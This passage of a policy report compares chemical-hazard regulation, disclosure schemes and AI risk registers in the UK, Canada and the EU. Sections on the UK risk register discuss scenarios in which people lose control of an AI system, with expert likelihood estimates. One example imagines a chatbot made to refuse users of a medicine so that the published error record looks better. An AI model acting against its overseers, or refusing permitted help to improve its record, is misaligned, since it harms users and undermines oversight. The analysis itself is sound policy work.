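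The table summarises the main duties in the Regulations and in HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, a guide for operators.

| | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | All measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences | The same |
| Documents | A prevention policy, usually short | A prevention policy, a full safety report and an internal emergency plan |
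| Planning beyond the site | No external emergency plan | The operator supplies information, and the local authority writes and tests an external plan |
| Information for the public | What the site does, its dangerous substances, how people will be warned, what they should do, and the date of the last routine inspection | The same, plus the main types of accident, their possible consequences and the control measures |

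The first row matters most for AI. Operators in both tiers have the same duty to prevent accidents, and the tier mainly affects how much they must write down and prove. The operator of a small site cannot skip a necessary precaution just because the site is in the lower tier. The Civil Contingencies Act, by contrast, imposes no general duty to prevent emergencies on any tier.

In the safety report, the operator must describe each possible major accident, what could trigger it, and either its probability or the conditions under which it might occur. It must also describe the measures that prevent or limit each accident, and identify neighbouring sites that could make one worse. The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner if the plant changes. The internal emergency plan must also cover unlikely disasters if they are reasonably foreseeable, such as several tanks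 catching fire after an explosion. Community Risk Registers may leave such events out.

The regulator is HSE, or the nuclear regulator at nuclear sites, working with the relevant environment agency. It must examine every safety report and tell the operator its conclusions. It also inspects sites, and must prohibit a site from operating if there is evidence that the precautions there are seriously deficient. It charges operators the full cost of the time it spends on them. BIS, then the government's business department, noted in its review of COMAH enforcement that a new upper-tier site must submit its safety report before it starts operating.

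The public sees much less than the regulator. The Regulations do not require the regulator to publish the full safety report or its conclusions about the report. The operator of an upper-tier site must, however, send practical information to people whom an accident could affect, whether or not they ask for it.

COMAH therefore relies on one expert reader with the power to close the plant, rather than on thousands of residents who would have to understand a technical report and then persuade the company to act. Until 2015, the rules did not require basic public information about every site. The 2015 Regulations also broadened a duty on neighbouring sites to share information where an accident at one could spread to another. This partly addresses the problem of the hundred councils, but it covers only sites that are close together, not distant sites that share a supplier.

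### Does COMAH work?

An operator can still influence its tier. HSE reported that when the government consulted on the 2015 rules, one operator said it might manage its stock to stay in the lower tier. This may be what a regulator should want, even if it looks like avoidance, because a site with less explosive material can do less damage, though more frequent deliveries might move some of the risk onto the roads. But a deployer that lowered its AI system's tier by rewriting the scenario would not make anybody safer.

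Quantity is also only a rough guide to risk. HSE explains that upper-tier sites have the potential to cause greater harm. They are not necessarily more likely to cause it, and a badly run site just below a threshold may be more dangerous than a well-run one above it. The regulator has to make up for this through inspection.

It is hard to say how many accidents COMAH has prevented. One European database recorded 421 major industrial accidents between 2000 and 2014, about 28 a year, but that count doesn't show how many there would have been under weaker rules. Major accidents are also too rare in any one country for a simple comparison. Suppose 300 plants each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major accident every year. The expected number over ten years would be three, and a law that halved the risk would reduce it to 1.5. But even if the law did nothing, there would be a 20% chance of no more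 than one accident in the decade, so a low count would be weak evidence that the law worked.

Individual accidents show more about how the system can fail. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that burned for days. Nobody died, probably because it happened early on a Sunday morning.

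Buncefield was already in the upper tier under an earlier version of COMAH. The official investigators found that the tank's gauge had stuck, as it had repeatedly in the months before, and that a separate switch meant to stop the filling had failed. People who assessed petrol depots had also assumed that the worst credible accident was a large pool of burning fuel, and did not expect an overfilled tank to cause such a violent explosion.

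The worst-case scenario was wrong, and a safeguard that existed on paper was not available when people needed it. Requiring a detailed report from an operator, and having an expert regulator read it, did not prevent either fault. The UK's emergency planning had similar faults. Its worst-case scenario for the pandemic was wrong, and its national plan for SARS was not available when people needed it.

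Afterwards, regulators and the industry drew up tougher standards to stop tanks overfilling, and in 2010 a court fined five companies. Those fines gave other operators who read about them a strong reason to check their own switches, but a council reading about Kensington and Chelsea faced no similar penalty under the Civil Contingencies Act.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The United States tried something closer to pure disclosure. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required many large factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The law did not require them to release less. The government publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

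Reported releases of chemicals that were on the list throughout fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. Fung and colleagues report that some manufacturers promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out. The prospect of publicity was apparently enough to prompt these promises, or perhaps managers were adding up their own waste for the first time. Weil and colleagues note that water companies and agencies also acted early when they had to disclose contaminants in drinking water.

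This is a problem for the simplest version of the action cycle, because the public had not yet done anything. Managers may have been guessing at how people would respond, though, so it does not refute the theory. Home buyers probably mattered little, because estate agents did not show them the figures. Investors may have mattered more. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures became public later cut their emissions more than their competitors did.

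Not all of the recorded fall was real, though. Fung and colleagues judge that disclosure reduced releases overall, but say that some companies may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals, while others only changed their definitions or estimation methods. Factories also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a threshold amount, so the total omits any they still release. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. If reported releases there had fallen from 100 tonnes to 50, the true fall might have been only 30 tonnes rather than 50.

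Separating the effect of disclosure from that of other rules is harder still, because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and Massachusetts had its own law on toxic chemicals. Some factories would have cut their releases anyway. Companies' reports can be checked against independent measurements. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, did this for lead and nitric acid and found that government air monitors did not show falls as large as those the companies reported.

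The inventory also counts chemicals by weight, which can hide increases in toxicity. Suppose a factory replaced 100 tonnes of a mild solvent with 10 tonnes of something 50 times as toxic. Its reported releases would fall by 90%, but their total toxicity would be five times as high. Similarly, a deployer that published only the total number of errors its AI system made could report an improvement after eliminating many trivial mistakes and adding a few dangerous ones.

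The evidence therefore supports a real effect, but a smaller one than the headline figure. The effect seems to have come from companies' concern for their reputation, and from environmental organisations that made a large technical database usable by ranking factories and letting people search the figures by postal code. A manager could then expect to see the company near the top of a list.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

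For years, the standard example of successful disclosure was the restaurant grading system that Los Angeles County adopted in 1997. Inspectors score each restaurant out of 100, taking off points for problems such as rodent droppings or staff who don't wash their hands. The restaurant must display the resulting A, B or C on a card where customers can see it. Diners need no expertise to understand the grade, see it just before deciding where to eat, and can easily choose another restaurant.

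Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used differences in when cities within the county adopted the grades. They compared restaurants' scores and takings before and after the change, and hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California. Hygiene scores rose. Restaurants with an A took more money and those with a C took less, and admissions fell by about 20%. Every step of the action cycle appeared to have worked, and Fung and colleagues used the scheme as their opening example of what transparency can do.

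The most important part of this result did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with more and better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before the grades began. Illness then fell back in Los Angeles, but also in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The grades probably caused little or none of the fall in Los Angeles.

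The scores are also open to doubt. An inspector who gives 89 points instead of 90 denies the restaurant an A and may have to face an angry owner. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, and that in New York a restaurant's score in one inspection was a poor predictor of its score in the next. Customers learn nothing from a grade that nearly every restaurant gets, and they may choose the dirtier kitchen if grades change at random.

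So the grades probably changed where people ate and may have made some kitchens cleaner, but there is no good evidence that they made fewer people ill. Researchers needed hospital records to see this, because the scheme would still look like a success if judged by inspection scores alone.

### The conditions for disclosure to work

Disclosure seems to change conduct when at least one reader can penalise the publisher for bad results, and the number of readers matters much less. HSE can close a chemical plant, investors can sell a polluter's shares, and diners can eat elsewhere, but a resident with a Community Risk Register can do very little. Many people affected by AI are in the same position as the resident. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an AI system cannot take the claim to another council, and a rejected job applicant is not a customer who can take their business elsewhere.

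The publisher also needs to report something that outsiders can compare. Tonnes of ammonium nitrate and pounds of lead are imperfect measures, but they mean the same thing at every site. Fung and colleagues describe how American states required hospitals to disclose medical errors without such a measure. It often took a long investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable complication. Few people were present when errors occurred, so hospitals could easily fail to report them. Most patients ignored the published results and relied on their doctor, family and friends. AI has similar difficulties because there is no agreed way to count a chatbot's bad advice, and often only the user sees it.

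Choosing a measure creates a problem because organisations will improve whatever they have to report. Weil and colleagues cite research suggesting that hospitals responded to some disclosure rules by discouraging high-risk patients. The health service in the earlier example, whose chatbot gave bad advice about one medicine, could similarly improve its published record by having the chatbot refuse to answer anyone who took that medicine. That might be the right decision if those users could ask a pharmacist. But if they had nowhere else to go, they would be worse off even though the register showed an improvement.

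Disclosure may also give the least help to the people most at risk. According to Fung and colleagues, older people, recent immigrants and people with less education were less able to use nutrition labels. After labels became compulsory, sales of high-fat salad dressings fell more in supermarkets in richer areas. A register that relies on users to protect themselves would probably have the same bias, so it would be a poor safeguard against concentrated risk.

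An organisation will take its register more seriously if a bad entry could do it more harm, but it will also have more reason to write entries that reveal nothing. Neither school of thought fully resolves this problem. COMAH addresses it by specifying what a safety report must contain and giving the full version to a regulator who can inspect the site, while the public gets a summary. The Buncefield explosion showed that this is still not enough unless somebody checks that the safeguards work, including the switch that was meant to stop the tank overfilling.

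Examining every report and visiting every site is expensive. It is feasible for chemical plants, which are few, large and hard to hide, but millions of organisations use AI. Lawmakers have mostly chosen cheaper forms of disclosure, such as public registers of government AI systems and New York City's requirement for published audits of hiring tools. Evidence from older schemes suggests that these disclosures will change conduct only where a regulator, a large customer or an organised group of users reads them and can respond.

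## How do the UK's national risk documents treat AI?

Someone has to estimate a published risk before anyone can act on it. Central government estimates the risks of floods and pandemics, and local responders start from its figures. It has done much less to estimate the risks of AI, which it mostly treats as a slow trend that makes other risks worse.

### Acute and chronic risks

The UK government divides national risks into two kinds. An **acute risk** is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. The government scores these risks for likelihood and impact in the National Risk Register. A **chronic risk** is a continuous problem that erodes the economy, security or way of life over many years. In its guide to the 2026 register, the government gives climate change, antimicrobial resistance (germs becoming harder to kill with drugs) and the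 "evolving impact" of AI as examples.

The government left chronic risks, including AI, out of the 2023 register while it worked out a separate way to assess them. *Professional Security*, a trade magazine, thought it a shame that they had not been updated, given how serious they were. They had no document of their own until the government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. It lists 26 risks but has entries on only 25, because the government was still reviewing its analysis of end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages private from everyone except the sender and the recipient.

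The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which wrote the Chronic Risks Analysis together, decided that estimates of probability and impact would work less well for widespread, long-lasting problems. Instead, they reviewed the literature, used workshops and existing scenarios to consider possible futures, and mapped which risks were most likely to affect each other. Each entry therefore has a few pages of description but no likelihood score, and so no tier. Readers can learn how AI and climate change might each do harm, but they can't use the entries to decide which to prepare for first.

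The AI entry is four pages long and concentrates on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, although many of the risks also apply to other systems. Its risks include biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses and attackers tampering with training data. A diagram links AI to seven other risks, two of them acute: cyber attacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The entry does not mention loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily stop it.

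The entry also warns that bias could make AI particularly harmful to vulnerable groups. A single tier can hide this kind of concentrated risk, and the entry doesn't estimate how many people it affects or indicate which systems are worst. A council that used AI to rank housing applications would learn from it to look for bias, but not how much to expect.

The government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. Much of the evidence in the AI entry dates from 2023. A gap of several years matters more for AI, which changes quickly, than it might for soil pollution.

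### AI in the 2026 register

The 2026 register lists 95 risks, and none appears to be a standalone entry for AI. The government's guide does not name AI among the most significant risks or the main additions. However, the government told Parliament in its annual resilience statement (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2026) that the register summarises all but the most sensitive classified risks, so a classified AI scenario is possible.

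AI does affect entries on other subjects. Whenever the government updates the register, the officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI contribute to it. The guide explains that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and letting less skilled people launch them. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the seven additions include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, at a time when AI is spreading and improving rapidly.

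Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that all three risks have a likelihood of 5–25%, which scores 4, and a moderate impact, meaning up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. These scores don't show how much of the risk comes from AI. If AI doubled the chance of an attack from 10% to 20%, the likelihood score would still be 4.

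The scores may also become outdated quickly. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, warned in *Cyber chief* that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This warning is compatible with the register's less certain 5–25%, because most attacks would do less damage than the register's reasonable worst-case scenario.

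The addition closest to an AI failure is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The guide's risk matrix gives it a likelihood of 5–25% over five years and a significant impact (4 out of 5), the same scores as severe space weather. Infosecurity Magazine describes a "digital outage" entry, apparently the same one, that could shut down emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems. It reports a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. These ranges presumably reflect the assessors' uncertainty, and they cover nine of the matrix's 25 cells.

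If an AI model that many organisations shared stopped working, it could cause an outage like this. But if the model kept running and wrongly refused benefits or gave bad medical advice, nothing would shut down, and the scenario would be little help.

### Loss of control and the government's AI risk register

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked in a written question whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis made no commitment. He replied that the government kept all risks in the register under review, and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, copied from parliamentary records by the website Parallel Parliament). The edition published five months later still classed AI as a chronic risk.

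Jarvis also referred to a separate AI risk register held by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It covers "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK", including risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, as well as loss-of-control scenarios. So the government has considered loss of control, but in the answer Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact for it and named nobody responsible for preparing for it.

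The government does not appear to have published this register, and Jarvis did not say whether it would, or whether Local Resilience Forums could see it. There may be good reasons to keep parts of it secret, such as details of how AI could help someone make a weapon. But the government already publishes general descriptions of terrorist attacks with scores, so the need for secrecy doesn't by itself rule out doing the same for some AI scenarios.

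In April 2026, other MPs (Siân Berry, Clive Lewis, Victoria Collins and Ben Lake) wrote to a minister and the chairs of two parliamentary committees to ask for a related change (Berry, 2026, *Calling for changes to the national risk register*). They wanted the register to include risks from the UK's lack of "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the technology it depends on. The government already treats the dominance of a few global technology companies as a chronic risk, so the MPs were also asking it to add a long-term problem to a register of sudden events.

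### Should the government score AI scenarios?

Classifying AI as a chronic risk leaves open whether the register should include events that AI causes. Climate change is also a chronic risk, but floods and heatwaves have their own scored entries. Antimicrobial resistance is chronic, while outbreaks of infectious disease are acute. By the same reasoning, job losses and gradual harm from bias belong in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, but a sudden loss of control or the failure of a widely used model could be an acute risk.

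Assessors would first need to define the outcome, as they do when they specify how much land a flood covers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a possible starting point with three degrees of severity:

- Deviation causes some harm, but too little to reach the economic threshold that US agencies use for a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain.
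- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

Emergency planners could do most about the bounded kind. A deviation may be too small to count as an emergency. The government could try to prevent a permanent catastrophe, but responders could do little after one.

Some experts have also estimated likelihoods. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian commentary, puts the chance of losing control of an AI system at 10–20% over the next five years. That would score 4 for likelihood in the UK register, the same as a pandemic caused by an unknown disease. If its impact were also rated catastrophic, the two risks would share a cell in the register's matrix, and it would be hard to justify giving only one of them a scored entry.

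The government assesses accidents over five years and malicious attacks over two. An AI system acting against its owner's wishes does not fit neatly into either group, so the method leaves unclear which period to use, and the score would depend on that choice. If the risk were constant, a 10–20% chance over five years would be about 4–9% over two, which could score either 3 or 4. The shorter period may suit AI better because AI changes quickly.

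*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts estimated that, on current trends, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years.

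These answers suggest that many experts think the risks are large, but the answers would be hard to put into a register. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the real total could be much lower, but a planner would need to know how much lower. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss also require very different preparations, and a British planner would need to know how much of the harm would happen in the UK.

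Some risk professionals object to a separate entry for AI. Yee-Sobraques (2026), in *The Infinite Surface*, argues that AI is "the infrastructure through which every other risk now travels" and not a risk category of its own. Investigators could trace the CrowdStrike outage to its starting point, whereas nobody can list all the ways AI might cause harm. AI entered financial firms' annual poll of operational risks in fifth place in 2026, but *Top 10 op risks* reports that the firms, many of which use AI themselves, disagreed about whether it was a risk in its own right or a driver of other risks.

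If AI had its own entry instead of being treated as a driver of other risks, planners might count a cyber attack that used AI under both the cyber entry and the AI entry. Hospitals that lost their computers would also need the same paper records and extra staff whether or not the attackers had used AI.

This works only if planners follow the links between risks, and there is reason to doubt that they do. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026), Jarvis said that policy makers were "encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks at every update. But the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found that current plans mostly deal with single emergencies rather than several that happen together or trigger each other. The committee quoted the director of MI5, the domestic security service, as saying that AI was "supercharging"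 risks ranging from cyber attacks to biological weapons.

A stronger objection to scoring is that a confident score for loss of control could mislead people, as the estimate of 200 deaths from an emerging disease did before Covid-19.

Leaving the scenario out can also do harm, as the omission of tower block fires before Grenfell showed. The government could publish a scenario with a wide range of scores, as it seems to have done for digital outages. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on its review of the national assessment, recommends building scenarios to explore uncertainty. A range of nine cells is not much use for ranking risks, but planners could still use the scenario to ask which services would stop, who would be in charge and what they would need. Publishing such a scenario seems better, on balance, than publishing none.

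### Where deployers can get an estimate

Local responders can adopt or adapt national estimates of likelihood instead of starting from scratch. The Cabinet Office says the version of the classified assessment finalised in autumn 2022 drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data.

An AI deployer may have no shared estimate of likelihood to start from. Suppose two councils use the same system to process benefit claims, and one guesses that it has a 2% chance of failing badly in the next five years while the other guesses 8%. If both give the failure an impact of 4, the risk is high for the first council and very high for the second under the 2012 matrix, although neither has better evidence. With a shared starting figure of 4%, the second council would at least have to explain why its own risk was double that.

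The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* does offer deployers a workshop exercise. An organisation picks several chronic risks, writes short scenarios about how they might combine, and follows the consequences over 20 years or more. It then considers what it could do and chooses three priorities. In the government's example, AI helps criminals write better ransomware while a shortage of skilled staff leaves companies unable to defend themselves. The exercise could help a company notice a danger it had missed, but it produces no likelihoods, and two companies that did it well could choose quite different priorities.

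Deployers can also measure how often their own system makes mistakes and ask the developer for its test results. For an outage, the register's figure of 5–25% over five years works out at about 1–6% a year. But that is the chance of a national disaster, and a council's own supplier could fail much more often without causing one. As Category 1 responders, councils can also use the classified assessment through their forum, while most private companies have only the public register.

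A national estimate would help most with failures that many deployers share, such as a fault in a popular model, because no single deployer can see how many others would fail at the same time. It would help much less with a system that one council had set up badly. It could also spread mistakes, as happened when the devolved governments copied the UK's pandemic scenario.

Businesses may soon have more need for estimates of how likely AI risks are. In November 2026 the Lords committee recommended "proportionate resilience requirements for businesses", with legal duties for those essential to national resilience, according to its news release *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026). If the government agreed, a bank or water company that relied on AI would have to decide how much preparation was proportionate, and it would currently have to estimate most of the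 likelihoods itself.

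## What must public bodies that use AI assess and publish?

Public bodies in several countries already have to assess the AI systems they use, and some must publish the results. The rules rarely require them to estimate how likely harm is. Canadian departments fill in a scored questionnaire, the European Union (EU) sorts systems by purpose, and American agencies look at how much a decision depends on the AI. British government departments publish a description of each system but don't assign it a risk tier.

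### How Canada scores a system

Canada's scheme is probably the closest existing match to a published, tiered register for AI deployers. A federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for a system that makes or helps an official make an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a benefit. The scheme does not cover provinces, cities or private companies.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. A department answers 65 questions about risk, and riskier answers carry more points:

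| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers the rest.

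Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and ways to appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, or 62, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. For example, a system that scores 90 for risk, or 53% of the maximum, is in Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it down to Level II, where the rules require fewer safeguards. A department can therefore avoid some safeguards by having enough others. This is reasonable if the others do the same job, but the tool only counts points, so good privacy protection could help a department avoid a rule that a person must make the final decision.

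Adding up points can also hide severe harm. A system with the highest possible score on every question about the decision and its impact, and no points on the other subjects, would have 60 points. That is a score of 36%, which the tool would class as moderate impact. A real system would score some points elsewhere, but it would need about 25 more to reach Level III. The questions about data also carry more points than the questions about impact, so a system with mild effects and sensitive data can score as highly as a harmful one with simple data.

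If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score, which is the opposite of planning for a reasonable worst case. Suppose a system would score 90 if the department knew all the answers, but the department is unsure about answers worth 10 of those points. The system would score 80, or 47%, and fall into Level II because the department lacked that information.

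The questionnaire covers concentrated risk better than the UK's national impact scores do. It includes questions about whether the system serves disadvantaged groups and how it affects disabled people. In 2023 the Secretariat added an analysis of effects by age, ethnicity, language, income and other characteristics, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The published answers might therefore show that a system is dangerous for one group, but the level would not, because the answers still go into the same total.

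### What each level requires

An appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the safeguards for each level. The table gives the main ones as of April 2024.

| Safeguard | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review by outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published account of how the system works | Same as Level III |
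| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Backup plan if the system is unavailable | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | No special approval | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

These obligations are much firmer than the British guidance on emergencies, under which responders should "consider" a specific plan for a risk rated very high. They also make the boundary between Levels II and III important, because scoring one point above or below 50% can determine whether a person has to make the final decision and whether the department needs a backup plan.

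The backup rule seems badly matched to outages in particular, because the harm from an outage depends on how many people need the service and how long they can wait. An outage in a Level II system that pays a routine benefit could leave more families without money than one in a Level III system that handles a few difficult cases.

Some duties apply at every level. Departments must consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions. The COMAH rules for chemical plants are similar in that operators in both tiers must prevent accidents.

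### A Level I system

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an Employment Insurance workload tool are 20 pages long. The tool sorts large amounts of data to help staff manage claims for this unemployment benefit, and the department gives priority to active claims.

It scored 30 for risk, which is 18% of the current maximum of 169 and makes it a Level I system. It scored 29 of the 77 points available for safeguards, or 38%. A deduction requires 80%, so its final score stayed at 30. The results page lists no requirement for peer review, an analysis of effects on different groups, or a public notice.

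The low level may well be right, since putting claims in order usually does less harm than refusing them. But a delay can hurt a claimant who is waiting for rent money. The department says officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, but this safeguard helps only clients who suspect a mistake. The department also says that a separate branch reviews contentious issues that have not been declared, to keep the process accurate and fair.

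The modest safeguard score had no effect, because the tool rewards a department for a high score but doesn't penalise it for a low one. The system could also have scored 12 more points for risk and stayed in Level I.

### Are the Canadian assessments complete and accurate?

The government introduced the directive in 2019, but five years later departments had published few assessments. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 in August 2024.

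Those numbers would be fine if only about 22 systems in departments needed an assessment, but there is no reliable total to compare them with. The government has since built a wider AI register, which the OECD describes as an early version that officials assembled from impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions, freedom of information requests and other existing records. The officials' use of other records suggests that the assessments did not cover every system.

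The Canadian government's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also noted that departments did not have to release information about completed peer reviews, and that the directive was unclear about when they had to publish an assessment. A later amendment, set out in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), requires the responsible official to approve the assessment as well as complete and publish it.

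Peer review is the main check on accuracy. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* requires reviewers to say whether the department answered every question accurately, whether its documents support the answers, and whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level. But Level I systems don't need a peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system as Level I avoids the review most likely to catch the mistake.

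The Secretariat oversees compliance and helps departments fill in the questionnaire, which may prevent some errors. One of its officials told the World Privacy Forum that the quality of assessments had improved over five years, but that official helps to run the scheme. No independent study seems to have re-scored a sample of systems to check whether departments put them in the right level.

### How the EU sorts AI systems

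The EU's AI Act, whose official text is on EUR-Lex, covers private companies as well as public bodies. It has four broad categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring.
- High-risk systems, which are either safety parts of regulated products or systems for purposes listed in Annex III to the Act. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring, policing, border control and decisions about public benefits.
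- Systems that need some transparency, such as chatbots, which must let people know they are dealing with a machine.
- Everything else, which has few specific duties.

(The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on developers.)

A system's risk tier depends mostly on its purpose, so a deployer can't lower the tier by estimating a lower probability or splitting a scenario in two. But this also means that a tool that ranks applicants for one job and a tool that helps decide benefits for a whole country can both be high-risk, with much the same duties, even though their risks are very different.

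A developer can still decide that a system with a listed purpose isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, but it must document its reasons and register the system. The European Commission proposed dropping this registration in 2025, but legislators rejected the idea, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). They did shorten the entry. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, removed two items from it, including a short summary of why the developer thinks the system isn't high-risk. The public will be able to see that a developer excluded a system and which exception it relied on, but not its reasoning. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

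Whether a tool must be registered can also depend on the definition of AI. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, point out that the Commission's guidelines exclude linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, from that definition. A city that used logistic regression to score people for benefit fraud might not have to register it. In Canada the test is whether a system assists or replaces an official's judgement, so the same tool would probably need an assessment.

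### What EU deployers will have to do

Article 26 sets out the general duties of anyone who deploys a high-risk system. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained, competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must also tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

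Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use a system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to set prices for life and health insurance. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants is usually exempt, although recruitment is a high-risk purpose.

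The assessment must describe:

- how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harm it could do to them
- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

This is closer to a good risk register entry than anything in the Canadian questionnaire, because the deployer has to name the group, the harm and the response together. A health service whose chatbot gave bad advice about one medicine would have to consider the people who take it, if it knew about them. The Act doesn't require a score, so there is no total that could hide the risk to a small group. But it gives no rule for deciding how strong the response should be.

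Deployers may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the developer, which could save a lot of work. After pilots of a similar assessment for Dutch public bodies, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended looking at ways to streamline assessments between organisations, especially when municipalities use the same algorithm. It also saw a strong need for a community where they could share what they learn. But municipalities could also copy any mistakes, as the UK's devolved governments did with the pandemic scenario.

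AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, doesn't need an Article 27 assessment, even though its failure could cause the kind of emergency that British responders plan for. Other laws cover the safety of that infrastructure, but the Act itself requires the least from deployers where a failure could affect the most people at once.

### What the public will see

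Before using most of the listed high-risk systems, public authorities must register and select the system they plan to use from an EU database. Other deployers may register voluntarily (EU AI Act, *Recital 131*). A public authority's entry must include summaries of its rights assessment and of any assessment that data protection law required. A bank that assesses its credit-scoring system must send the results to a regulator but doesn't have to publish them.

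Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the EU register that only the Commission and the relevant national regulators can see. Even there, the authority doesn't have to include the summary of its rights assessment. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. There are good security reasons for keeping some details of police systems secret, but those systems can also do some of the most serious harm to individuals.

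The database could help identify the risk of common-cause failure. Each public authority has to link its entry to the developer's, so a regulator or researcher could count how many authorities depend on the same system and see, for example, whether a hundred councils all rely on it. The count would leave out most private deployers, though, and might miss cases where two developers had built different products on the same underlying model.

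### What applies in December 2026

Very little of this is in force yet. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their regulators.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Most prohibitions | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI for making sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
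| Registration of listed high-risk systems | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer duties and rights assessments for listed purposes | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use or on the market | 2 August 2030 |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that the duty to register formally still applies from August, because the amending law did not change the date. This looks like an oversight. The database doesn't exist yet, and the Commission will set it up in the second half of 2027, according to Henning (2026) in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*. A deployer could also argue that there is nothing to register yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those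 postponed.

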